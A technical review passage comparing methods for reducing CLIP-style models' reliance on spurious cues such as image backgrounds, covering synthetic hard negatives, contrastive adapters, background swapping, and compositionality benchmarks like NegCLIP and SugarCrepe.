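Hard negatives can also come from combining embeddings already in the batch, which requires no new captions or images. This approach had worked well for models trained only on images, but in October 2026 Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that most of the same methods made CLIP worse.

Each of the six compared strategies builds a caption negative for image embedding $\mathbf{v}_i$ from one or two of the 256 most similar wrong captions, $\mathbf{t}_j$ and $\mathbf{t}_l$, and scales it to length one. Each strategy also builds image negatives for each caption in the same way.

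| Strategy | Synthetic caption embedding |
|---|---|
| 1. Interpolation | $\alpha\mathbf{v}_i+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{t}_j$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 |
| 2. Extrapolation | $\mathbf{t}_j+\beta(\mathbf{t}_j-\mathbf{v}_i)$, with $\beta$ between 1 and 1.5 |
| 3. Mixing | $\gamma\mathbf{t}_j+(1-\gamma)\mathbf{t}_l$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 |
| 4. Noise | $\mathbf{t}_j$ plus a small random vector |
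| 5. Gradient step | $\mathbf{t}_j$ plus a small step in the direction that raises its similarity with $\mathbf{v}_i$ |
| 6. Sign step | The same, but using only the sign of each coordinate of that direction |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch on 1.7 million image-caption pairs. Ordinary CLIP reached 10.4% on ImageNet, and adding all six strategies reduced this to 7.6%. Strategies 1 and 2, which blend image and text embeddings, were the main cause. CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions of the shared space. Extrapolation pushed the synthetic captions out of the text region, and 88% of them were easier to reject than almost any of the real hard negatives.

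Interpolation failed for the opposite reason. It makes a synthetic caption by moving a wrong caption towards the image, which also moves it towards the true caption. The synthetic captions had an average similarity of 0.33 to the true caption, compared with 0.19 for random captions. Training then pushed the model away from part of the right answer. Giakoumoglou and colleagues call this positive leakage.

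They replaced the image's embedding with the true caption's in strategies 1 and 2 to try to avoid the gap. Accuracy was still only 8.7% because the leakage was worse. Interpolated captions now had a similarity of 0.48 with the true caption.

Using only mixing and noise, which involve neither the image nor its true caption, brought accuracy back to 10.0%. The remaining problem was the learned temperature, which fell to its minimum of 0.01 within half an epoch of adding the synthetic negatives. A lower temperature reduces the loss on any image whose true caption already has the highest similarity, without improving the embeddings, which may be why it fell so quickly.

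Fixing the temperature at 0.07 raised accuracy to 11.0%. The resulting method, SNAP, combines mixing, noise and a fixed temperature. The table compares it with simpler alternatives.

| Method | Temperature | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Learned | 10.4% |
| CLIP | Fixed | 10.1% |
| CLIP with existing hard negatives repeated | Fixed | 10.4% |
| CLIP with existing hard negatives weighted as in DiHT | Fixed | 10.5% |
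| Noise only | Fixed | 10.6% |
| Mixing only | Fixed | 10.8% |
| SNAP | Fixed | 11.0% |

SNAP is 0.9 points better than CLIP with the same fixed temperature, and weighting the existing hard negatives achieves almost half of that gain. The improvement over ordinary CLIP varied from 0.3 to 1.1 points across three training runs. On a dataset of 7.2 million pairs, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.3%. SNAP adds only about 9% to the training time, but it is sensitive to the number of synthetic negatives. Accuracy was highest with 128 per pair and fell to 4.3% with 1,024.

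Mixing can also recreate the true caption without using it. Suppose that an embedding represents the object and the background equally, so that "a duck on a lake" and "a gull in a car park" each have a similarity of 0.5 with the gull photograph. Their average represents both the gull and the lake, and has a similarity of about 0.71. This effect seems to have been small in SNAP's training, since mixed captions had an average similarity of 0.23 with the true one. SNAP doesn't filter out false negatives among the captions it mixes.

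None of the SNAP experiments measured reliance on backgrounds. Mixing "a duck on a lake" with "a swan on a lake" would produce a negative that satisfies the condition, but mixing captions about kettles and trucks would not. SNAP can therefore strengthen a useful comparison already in the batch, but it can't create one if no other caption involves a lake.

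## How well does contrastive fine-tuning reduce reliance on spurious cues?

Training with hard negatives can greatly reduce a model's reliance on the background. On Waterbirds, one such method raised an image classifier's worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 88.5%, and a related method raised a CLIP model's from 25.7% to 86.9%. But the hard negatives account for only part of these gains, since several methods that don't use them do about as well, including ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and pasting objects onto new backgrounds.

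### Correct-N-Contrast

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, introduced a way to choose hard negatives when nobody has labelled the spurious feature. They worked with ordinary image classifiers, not with CLIP, so their training images have class labels but no captions. The method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and record its prediction for each training image. On Waterbirds, such a classifier tends to answer "waterbird" when it finds water, so its predictions give a rough guide to the backgrounds. Light training or strong regularization keeps it from simply memorizing the labels.
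2. Train a second classifier on comparisons between images. For each image, called the anchor, the positives have the same class but a different prediction from the first classifier. The negatives have a different class but the same prediction.

If the anchor is a gull on a lake, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water. These negatives can remove the shortcut because they share the anchor's background but show a different kind of bird. The positives are hard positives, meaning they show the same kind of bird as the anchor but look different from it.

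With $z$ for the anchor's embedding, $z_m^+$ for the positives and $z_n^-$ for the negatives, the contrastive loss for one positive $z^+$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z^\top z^+/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z^\top z_m^+/\tau}+\sum_n e^{z^\top z_n^-/\tau}}$$

The second classifier trains on a weighted sum of this loss and the usual classification loss.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound that explains why pulling the groups together should help. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ be the largest average distance between the embeddings of two groups in the same class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Then, with high probability,

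$$\text{worst-group loss}-\text{average loss}\;\leq\; B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}+\text{sampling error}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the final layer's weights and $C_1$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the classifier's output. If both groups have nearly the same embeddings, the final layer can't treat them very differently. The bound only limits the gap, though. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have no gap and would be useless, so the method also needs the classification loss.

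The table compares the method with three others on Waterbirds and CelebA. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The CelebA task is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature, since only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. Just Train Twice trains a second classifier with extra copies of the images the first one got wrong. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates on the group with the highest loss and needs a group label for every training image.

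| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6%, 97.3% | 47.7%, 94.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8%, 89.3% | 81.5%, 88.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5%, 90.9% | 88.8%, 89.9% |
| Group DRO | 89.9%, 92.0% | 88.9%, 93.9% |

Correct-N-Contrast comes within 1.4 points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy without any group labels in training, but it needs the first classifier to have learned the shortcut. That classifier's output matched the background for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and the person's gender for 84.0% on CelebA. In a test with coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours and replaced a quarter of them at random, and worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%. Just Train Twice did worse still, at 43.6%.

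### How much do the hard negatives contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the method with looser rules for choosing positives and negatives. These versions provide the most direct evidence about what hard negatives add.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3%, 96.8% | 61.5%, 90.4% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2%, 95.6% | 79.2%, 89.5% |
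| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1%, 93.6% | 75.0%, 88.2% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5%, 90.9% | 88.8%, 89.9% |

Contrastive training without selected examples did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training. Using hard positives raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA, and adding hard negatives raised it by another 6 and 10 points. Choosing negatives by prediction alone (third row) means that images of the anchor's own class can become false negatives. On CelebA, this method did worse than choosing negatives by class alone.

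The gull example shows why hard positives have such a large effect. The model again uses only the background, with the same similarities and temperature as before. The anchor is a gull on a lake, with one positive and three negatives.

| Positive | Negatives | Loss using only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Landbirds on land | 0.020 |
| Waterbird on land | Landbirds on land | 1.386 |
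| Waterbird on land | Landbirds on water | 6.101 |

A model that uses only the bird has a loss of 0.020 in all three cases. The hard positive alone makes the background useless, because the positive and the negatives are all on land. Hard negatives go further by making it point to the wrong answer.

Some of the gain could also come from reweighting. Both kinds of selection show the model the rare images much more often, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Just Train Twice also repeats such images but uses no contrastive loss, and it scored about as well as the version with hard positives and random negatives. Hard negatives put Correct-N-Contrast ahead, but they also show the model more of the 184 landbirds on water, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of contrast from that of reweighting.

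### Contrastive adapters for frozen CLIP models

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, applied similar sampling to CLIP without changing its encoders. They computed the embeddings once and trained an adapter, a small two-layer network that turns each image embedding $u$ into a new one:

$$f(u)=W_2^\top\,\sigma(W_1^\top u)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. The model then picks the class whose text embedding is closest to $f(u)$, as in zero-shot classification. The adapters have roughly 200,000 to 260,000 parameters, about 1% as many as a ResNet-50.

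Zero-shot CLIP replaces the first classifier. The anchors are images that it gets wrong, and the positives are images of the same class that it gets right. The negatives are images of other classes whose embeddings are closest to the anchor's. This rule for choosing negatives is less precise than Correct-N-Contrast's, since a landbird's embedding may be close to a waterbird's either because both are on land or because the birds look alike. A second loss matches images to the class names, with images that CLIP gets wrong appearing as often as those it gets right.

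The table compares contrastive adapters with simpler ways to use the same frozen embeddings. Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, trains only a linear classifier, on data with groups of equal size. Zhang and Ré gave this method no group labels and instead estimated the groups from CLIP's mistakes. The table shows the better of two versions of the method.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
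|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6%, 92.2% | 74.0%, 81.9% | 25.7%, 87.3% | 62.1%, 71.9% |
| Linear probe | 7.9%, 93.5% | 11.9%, 94.7% | 65.9%, 97.6% | 28.3%, 94.7% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8%, 96.0% | 36.1%, 94.2% | 78.4%, 97.8% | 36.7%, 94.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.9%, 91.8% | 89.6%, 91.8% | 65.9%, 96.1% | 83.7%, 91.2% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7%, 89.4% | 90.0%, 90.7% | 86.9%, 96.2% | 84.6%, 90.4% |

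Because the encoders stay frozen, the improvement must come from information already in CLIP's embeddings. This supports the idea that CLIP often encodes the core feature but gives it too little weight.

The contrastive adapter does much better than last-layer retraining on Waterbirds but is less than a point better on CelebA, so equalizing the groups may be enough there. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the hard negatives from the effects of the hard positives and the extra weight on CLIP's mistakes.

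Last-layer retraining works much better when the real group labels are available. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 classifier on images with balanced groups and reached 90.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Correct-N-Contrast, which retrains the whole network, reached 88.5%. The two results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a small amount of group-labelled data can replace hard-negative training.

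Contrastive adapters are also a poor choice when there is no spurious cue. In the Living-17 dataset, the groups are subtypes of a class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". With ResNet-50 embeddings, the contrastive adapter got 62.0% of the worst group right, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary adapter.

### Naming the cue in words

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) gave the model a text description of the spurious cue through CLIP's text encoder. To find possible cues, they ran an object detector over the training images and compared CLIP's accuracy on a class with and without each detected object. CLIP's ResNet-50 was more than 60 percentage points more accurate on baby pacifiers when the picture included a baby, and 45 points more accurate on can openers when it included a can. A person then has to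 decide whether each object is spurious, because accuracy can also fall when a relevant feature is missing, such as the yellow colour of a taxi.

They kept both encoders frozen and trained only the projections into the shared space. Their method adds as many as four losses to the ordinary CLIP loss. Two of them pull together images or prompts of the same class and push apart those of different classes. The other two do the same for the spurious feature, so images or prompts with water move away from those with land. None of the losses selects hard negatives. The spurious losses push waterbirds on water away from waterbirds on land, whereas Correct-N-Contrast pulls them together.

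The added losses made little difference to accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.9%, 90.8% | 34.0%, 88.5% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 54.4%, 93.5% | 58.1%, 96.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.7%, 83.3% | 90.8%, 94.1% |
| Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning | 77.1%, 81.3% | 89.7%, 97.2% |
| With the spurious prompt loss | 77.5%, 84.7% | 89.7%, 97.1% |
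| With the spurious image loss | 77.5%, 83.2% | 90.5%, 96.9% |

Yang and colleagues report gains of 23 and 32 points in worst-group accuracy over supervised training. But fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, on captions such as "a photo of a waterbird", achieves almost all of these gains. Wang and colleagues found no such advantage for the contrastive loss on ColoredCOCO, so the result may depend on the dataset or the length of training.

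The new losses changed which parts of the image appeared to matter. Yang and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced the answer and scored how well they overlapped with the bird, relative to the maps for wrong classes. In the worst group, the ResNet-50's score rose from 0.128 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.587 with the spurious image loss. But worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so either the heat maps are a poor guide to what the model uses or the model found the right answers in another way.

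The method failed on can openers, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 75% to between 68% and 72% after fine-tuning. Can openers come in many shapes, their metal parts look like cans, and there were few training images. Yang and colleagues note that a model that relies less on the can may start relying on another spurious cue.

### Why CelebA is a different case

Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their fine-tuning experiments because zero-shot CLIP was no worse at recognizing blond hair on men than on women. Supervised classifiers often learn to associate blond hair with women, but CLIP had not learned this association from its captions. Zhang and Ré found a gap of 8 to 10 points between CLIP's average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result because the worst group may not be blond men.

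Training a linear probe on CelebA with CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9% while raising average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7%. The embeddings contain information about gender, and the probe learned to use it because doing so improved accuracy on the training set. In this case, the contrastive adapter mainly prevented a shortcut that fine-tuning would otherwise have created, so its 90.0% on CelebA is not evidence that it repaired a flaw in CLIP.

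### Finding the cue by region

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, looked for cues without asking a person to name or judge them. Their method, RAVL, takes a fine-tuned CLIP model and a set of labelled images and works as follows:

1. It divides each image into regions, embeds each region and groups similar regions into clusters. One cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies.
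2. For each cluster, it checks how often the region most responsible for a wrong answer comes from that cluster. It discards clusters that are rarely responsible.
3. It ranks the remaining clusters by how much the model's accuracy on each class differs between images with and without them.

To test this, Varma and colleagues planted correlations in the training data, such as a red rectangle that appears with one digit, or two objects that appear together in photographs. They kept the 654 fine-tuned models that had learned the planted shortcut. On average, 61.8% of RAVL's ten top-ranked regions contained the planted cue. The reported 191% improvement is over the next best score, 21.2%, which came from ranking the regions at random. For the strongest shortcuts, RAVL scored 91.1%, compared with 42.0% for the detection method of Yang and colleagues. All the methods received the correct outlines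 of the regions, which would make the task easier than in normal use.

RAVL then fine-tunes the model again, using the spurious regions as hard negatives. If pictures of butterflies usually contain flowers, the flower regions become negatives for the word "butterfly". They contain the cue but no butterfly, so they meet the condition for removing the shortcut. One part of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}+\sum_r e^{s_r/\tau}}$$

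where $s^+$ is the similarity between the label and the best-matching non-spurious region of its image, $s_j$ is the same for an image $j$ of another class, and $s_r$ is the similarity with spurious region $r$.

The 654 models were used only to test whether RAVL could find the cue. The main reported gain from fine-tuning, 8.2%, comes from the 106 photograph experiments in which RAVL had identified the cue most accurately.

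| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning | 31.0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning with rare combinations repeated | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | 30.7% | 69.2% |
| RAVL | 40.8% | 70.2% |

The 8.2% is a relative gain, equal to 3.1 percentage points over repeating the rare combinations. Across a wider set of 192 experiments, the advantage was only 1.3 points. Repetition therefore accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, and the rest is the combined effect of the hard negatives and training on separate regions. RAVL is the only method in the table that also improved overall accuracy by more than 5 points, but it still misclassified most images in the worst group.

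Varma and colleagues also found shortcuts that nobody had deliberately introduced. CLIP's ViT-B/16 was 48 points better at recognizing fast-food restaurants when the picture contained a shop sign. A CLIP model for medical images was 15 points better at detecting an enlarged heart when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing.

### Removing objects and swapping backgrounds

Another approach is to edit the training images to remove the correlation. Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, did this for models that retrieve captions for images. When they erased the frisbee from a photograph of dogs playing, CLIP still retrieved a caption about dogs sharing a frisbee.

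They used an image-filling program to remove objects from training pictures and deleted the matching words from the captions. "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over", which is ungrammatical but fits the new picture. This produced 45,467 extra pairs for MS-COCO and 4,650 for Flickr30k, a similar but smaller dataset. They then trained the models on the original and edited pairs with their usual losses. An original and its edited version could act as hard negatives for each other if they were in the same batch, but the method doesn't deliberately put them together.

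Kim and colleagues removed objects from test images and checked whether the top-ranked caption mentioned something still in the image and didn't mention what they had removed. On MS-COCO, CLIP's score rose from 59.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 70.1% with hard-negative fine-tuning, but on Flickr30k it rose only from 60.2% to 61.4%. Performance on unedited MS-COCO images hardly changed, with a correct caption ranked first for 65.6% of images instead of 65.5%. Because the training and test images went through the same editing process, some of the gain could come from familiarity with edited images.

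Picture quality mattered less than caption quality. Covering the removed object with a plain patch instead of a realistic background still gave a score of about 69%. Replacing the shortened captions with new ones from a captioning program reduced the score to 61.9%.

Roder and Schweighofer edit the background instead of the objects. They train a small network on only 287 hand-marked Waterbirds images to mark which patches of an image belong to the object. Another program fills in the background where the bird was, and they then paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They train the classifier on these images in the usual way, without a contrastive loss or hard negatives.

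When the training data included the rare groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), contrastive fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50 classifier's worst-group accuracy to more than 2 points above what last-layer retraining achieved. The advantage was much larger when Roder and Schweighofer removed all examples of these groups from the training set.

| Method | With rare groups | Without rare groups |
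|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Background swapping | Over 92% | About 92% |

Last-layer retraining can't balance groups that have no examples. Correct-N-Contrast has the same weakness, since it chooses its positives and negatives from real images and assumes the training set has at least one from each group. Background swapping creates the missing combinations of object and background. Waterbirds suits this method especially well, though, because its test images were also made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds.

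### Do the gains extend beyond the training data?

Most of these experiments use the same task and cue for training and testing. A stronger test is whether fine-tuning on one dataset makes a model more robust on another. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds.

StarFT adds a second loss to ordinary contrastive fine-tuning. A language model suggests spurious descriptions, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach", and the program adds them to the captions. For image $i$, let $q_i$ be the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the altered captions of other classes, and let $\tilde q_i$ be those of the original CLIP. The extra loss is the average difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

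$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Star}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde q_i\,\Vert\,q_i)$$

This discourages the model from learning new links between the spurious descriptions and the images. It uses captions of the wrong classes, but only to keep their scores close to the original ones. It doesn't select hard negatives or push them away.

Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.9% to 21.5%, while StarFT raised it to 40.2%. Average accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 90.1%. The improvement transfers to new data, but the worst-group score is less than half of what the methods trained on Waterbirds achieve.

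It isn't clear how much the spurious descriptions contribute. On four altered versions of ImageNet, average accuracy was 60.6% with ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and 63.2% when the extra loss used normal captions. Adding random words raised it to 63.8%, and spurious descriptions raised it to 64.2%. Most of this gain therefore comes from keeping the model close to the original CLIP. That can't fully explain the Waterbirds result, where StarFT did much better than the original CLIP.

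*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) tested transfer to new classes with ImageNet classifiers rather than CLIP, and used no negatives. A language model lists the features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation program finds them in the image. During fine-tuning, one loss increases the influence of these regions on the classifier's answer, a second reduces the influence of everything else, and a third keeps the model's predictions stable.

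Fine-tuning four models on just 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, improved their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The average gain was 7.3 points for the 500 classes and 8.0 points for the classes left out of fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose slightly for both groups. Fine-tuning apparently reduced the models' reliance on an object's surroundings in general, including for classes it left out.

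Reducing the influence of the surroundings mattered more than rewarding the listed features. For one of the models, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%. Removing the loss that penalizes the surroundings lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 19.1%, while removing the loss that rewards the listed features left it at 24.1%.

These tests cover new images and new classes, but they don't show whether removing one named cue makes a model less reliant on a different kind of cue. The retrieval results and the can opener example suggest that it may not.

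### What each method requires

*SAGE* does not train the model, so it avoids having to choose a cue. For each image, it tries 80 prompt templates and keeps the one with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. On Waterbirds, this raised the average worst-group accuracy of five models from 36.7% to 44.9%, while choosing a template at random gave 40.1%. ViT-L/14 improved by 20 points, but the ResNet-50 improved by only 0.3. The benefit may vary this much because, with only two classes, the difference between the scores measures how confident the model is, whether or not it is right.

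The next table lists what each method needs besides a trained model and class labels. Accuracies are for Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy first. The starting point is ordinary training for Correct-N-Contrast and background swapping, and zero-shot CLIP for the others.

| Method | Hard negatives? | What it needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | Yes | Rare combinations in the training data | 62.6%, 97.3% | 88.5%, 90.9% |
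| Contrastive adapters, ViT-L/14 | Yes | Images that CLIP gets wrong | 25.7%, 87.3% | 86.9%, 96.2% |
| RAVL | Yes, as regions | Image regions and a labelled validation set | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spurious prompt loss, ViT-L/14 | No | The name of the cue | 34.0%, 88.5% | 89.7%, 97.1% |
| Object removal | No | The location of each object | Not tested | Not tested |
| Background swapping | No | Object outlines for a few hundred images | 74.9%, 93.6% | Over 92%, 95.0% |
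| StarFT | No | A list of likely cues | 25.9%, 87.1% | 40.2%, 90.1% |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | No | A list of features and a segmentation program | Not tested | Not tested |
| *SAGE*, ViT-L/14 | No | A set of prompts, but no training labels | 27.6%, 88.6% | 47.8%, 90.2% |

Most of the CLIP methods also train on the task, which by itself helps average accuracy, so they appear to improve it without a tradeoff. Compared with an ordinary adapter trained on the same images, the contrastive adapter lost 1.6 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 and 6.6 points with the ResNet-50. Correct-N-Contrast lost 6.4 points compared with ordinary training.

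Some of this loss is hard to avoid because the usual Waterbirds average gives most weight to the common groups, where the background is a useful clue. Roder and Schweighofer instead weight every test image equally, and removing the shortcut then raises the average.

Methods that need no group labels for training may still use them for validation. Zhang and Ré used a validation set with group labels to choose their settings, and Yang and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training. Someone who doesn't know which cue to look for couldn't do either, and might get a lower worst-group accuracy than in these experiments.

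## Do hard-negative captions create new shortcuts?

Training on hard negatives, which are captions edited to be wrong, can teach a model to recognize the editing instead of what the caption means. The model then rejects the wrong captions in its training data, but it may also reject a correct caption that has been reworded. Newer methods reduce this problem by adding correct rewordings, or avoid hard negatives altogether. Most of this work measures how well a model distinguishes details in captions, which can improve even if the model still relies just as much on image backgrounds.

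### Why CLIP can ignore word order

CLIP often can't tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues measured this with four tests, called ARO, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). In two of the tests, the model saw a photograph and chose between the right caption and one with two parts swapped. CLIP scored 63% when the swap reversed a relation and 62% when it mixed up attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door", where guessing would score 50% on either test. In the other two, the model had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. CLIP scored 46% and 59%, where guessing would score 20%.

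A bag-of-words model treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced this behaviour to the training task. When they shuffled the words in all the captions of two retrieval datasets, most models lost little accuracy. A random batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the words alone usually identify the right one. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why CLIP ignores "not". Web captions rarely contain phrases like "a dog not on the grass", so a model seldom has to distinguish that from "a dog on the grass".

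The image and text embeddings may still contain the missing information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that the problem arises when images are compared with text, not within either modality alone.

### How NegCLIP works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a remedy, NegCLIP, which adds two kinds of hard negative to each batch. The first is a caption in which a program has swapped two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases, so "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". The second is a real photograph, chosen from the three with the highest CLIP similarity to the original. It joins the batch with its own caption and an edited version of that caption.

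A batch of $N$ images now has $2N$ captions. The half of the loss that chooses a caption for each image becomes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s^-_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s^-_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ with the edited version of caption $j$. The other half, which chooses an image for each caption, leaves out the edited captions because no image matches them.

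Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/32 this way on MS-COCO raised its score from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. On the two word-order tests, its scores rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also reported no substantial loss on five ordinary classification and retrieval tasks. Other researchers soon developed similar methods, but a test published in 2023 cast doubt on what these models had learned.

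### When the text gives the answer away

Swapping and replacing words by rule often produces nonsense, such as "olives and grapes inside a plate". *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can use this to pick the correct caption without seeing the image. The paper tested two text-only models, one that judges whether a statement is plausible and one that checks grammar. Choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tests.

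Their own test, SugarCrepe, removes these clues in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes wrong captions that are fluent and make sense.
2. People discard any that happen to fit the image.
3. A program measures how much more plausible and grammatical the right caption is than the wrong one. It then discards examples until positive and negative differences are equally common.

The text-only models score about 50% on the 7,512 examples that remain. Each wrong caption is the right caption with something replaced, two parts swapped or something added.

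Hsieh and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on MS-COCO with different kinds of rule-edited negatives. The table compares the results on captions edited by the older rules with those on SugarCrepe.

| Training | Older: replace | Older: swap | Older: negate | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe: add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.7% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
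| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| With replacements | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| With swaps | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| With negations | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The model trained on replacements came within a point of human accuracy on the older replacement test. On SugarCrepe, no kind of hard negative raised accuracy more than 10 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and the best model was 23 points behind people on swaps. The gains over the original CLIP were larger, up to 15 points on additions, but about 10 of those 15 points came from ordinary fine-tuning.

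Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the models had learned artifacts of the editing rules. Scores on the older tests rose most when the same rule produced the training and test captions. In the extreme case of negation, a model can reach 99.5% just by rejecting captions that contain "no" or "not". Not all of the improvement was an artifact, since training on replacements still added 3.5 to 4.6 points on SugarCrepe, which lacks those clues.

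SugarCrepe has no negated captions, but *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) provides 228,246 fluent ones, such as "A woman walks on the beach without her dog" for a picture that includes the dog. NegCLIP scored the true caption higher 62.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the original CLIP. NegCLIP had beaten CLIP on an older negation test with clumsier wording, which again suggests that it had learned to recognize clumsy captions.

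### How a new shortcut can protect an old one

The gull example shows why this matters for backgrounds. With the caption "a duck on a lake" in the batch, a model that uses only the background had a loss of 0.700, so training pushed it towards the bird. Now suppose that a program made the duck caption by editing, and the model can detect this from the wording. If it subtracts 1 from the similarity of every edited caption, the duck caption gets 0 and the loss falls to

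$$\ln(1+3e^{-5})\approx 0.020$$

This loss equals that of a model that uses only the bird, so the hard negative no longer pushes the model being trained away from the background shortcut.

The model would also give the correct caption "a seagull on a lake" a similarity of 0 if the same editing program had produced it. Adding such captions to the training data as correct matches would expose the problem, because the model's loss on the seagull caption would be $\ln 4\approx 1.386$, while a model that uses only the bird would still have a loss of 0.020.

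### Hard positives

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) tests whether models wrongly reject captions that have been reworded without changing their meaning. It pairs each image with an original caption, such as "cutting board next to pan", a hard negative ("cutting board far from pan") and a hard positive ("cutting board near pan"). A second set of captions swaps whole phrases without changing the meaning, as in "the open door and the crouched cat" for "the crouched cat and the open door".

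Earlier tests required only the original caption to outscore the hard negative. Kamath and colleagues required two correct captions to outscore it, which would happen by chance a third of the time. They also measured brittleness, the share of images for which only one of the two correct captions outscored the negative. The table shows results for replaced words.

| Model | Original caption wins | Both correct captions win | Brittleness |
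|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Trained on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

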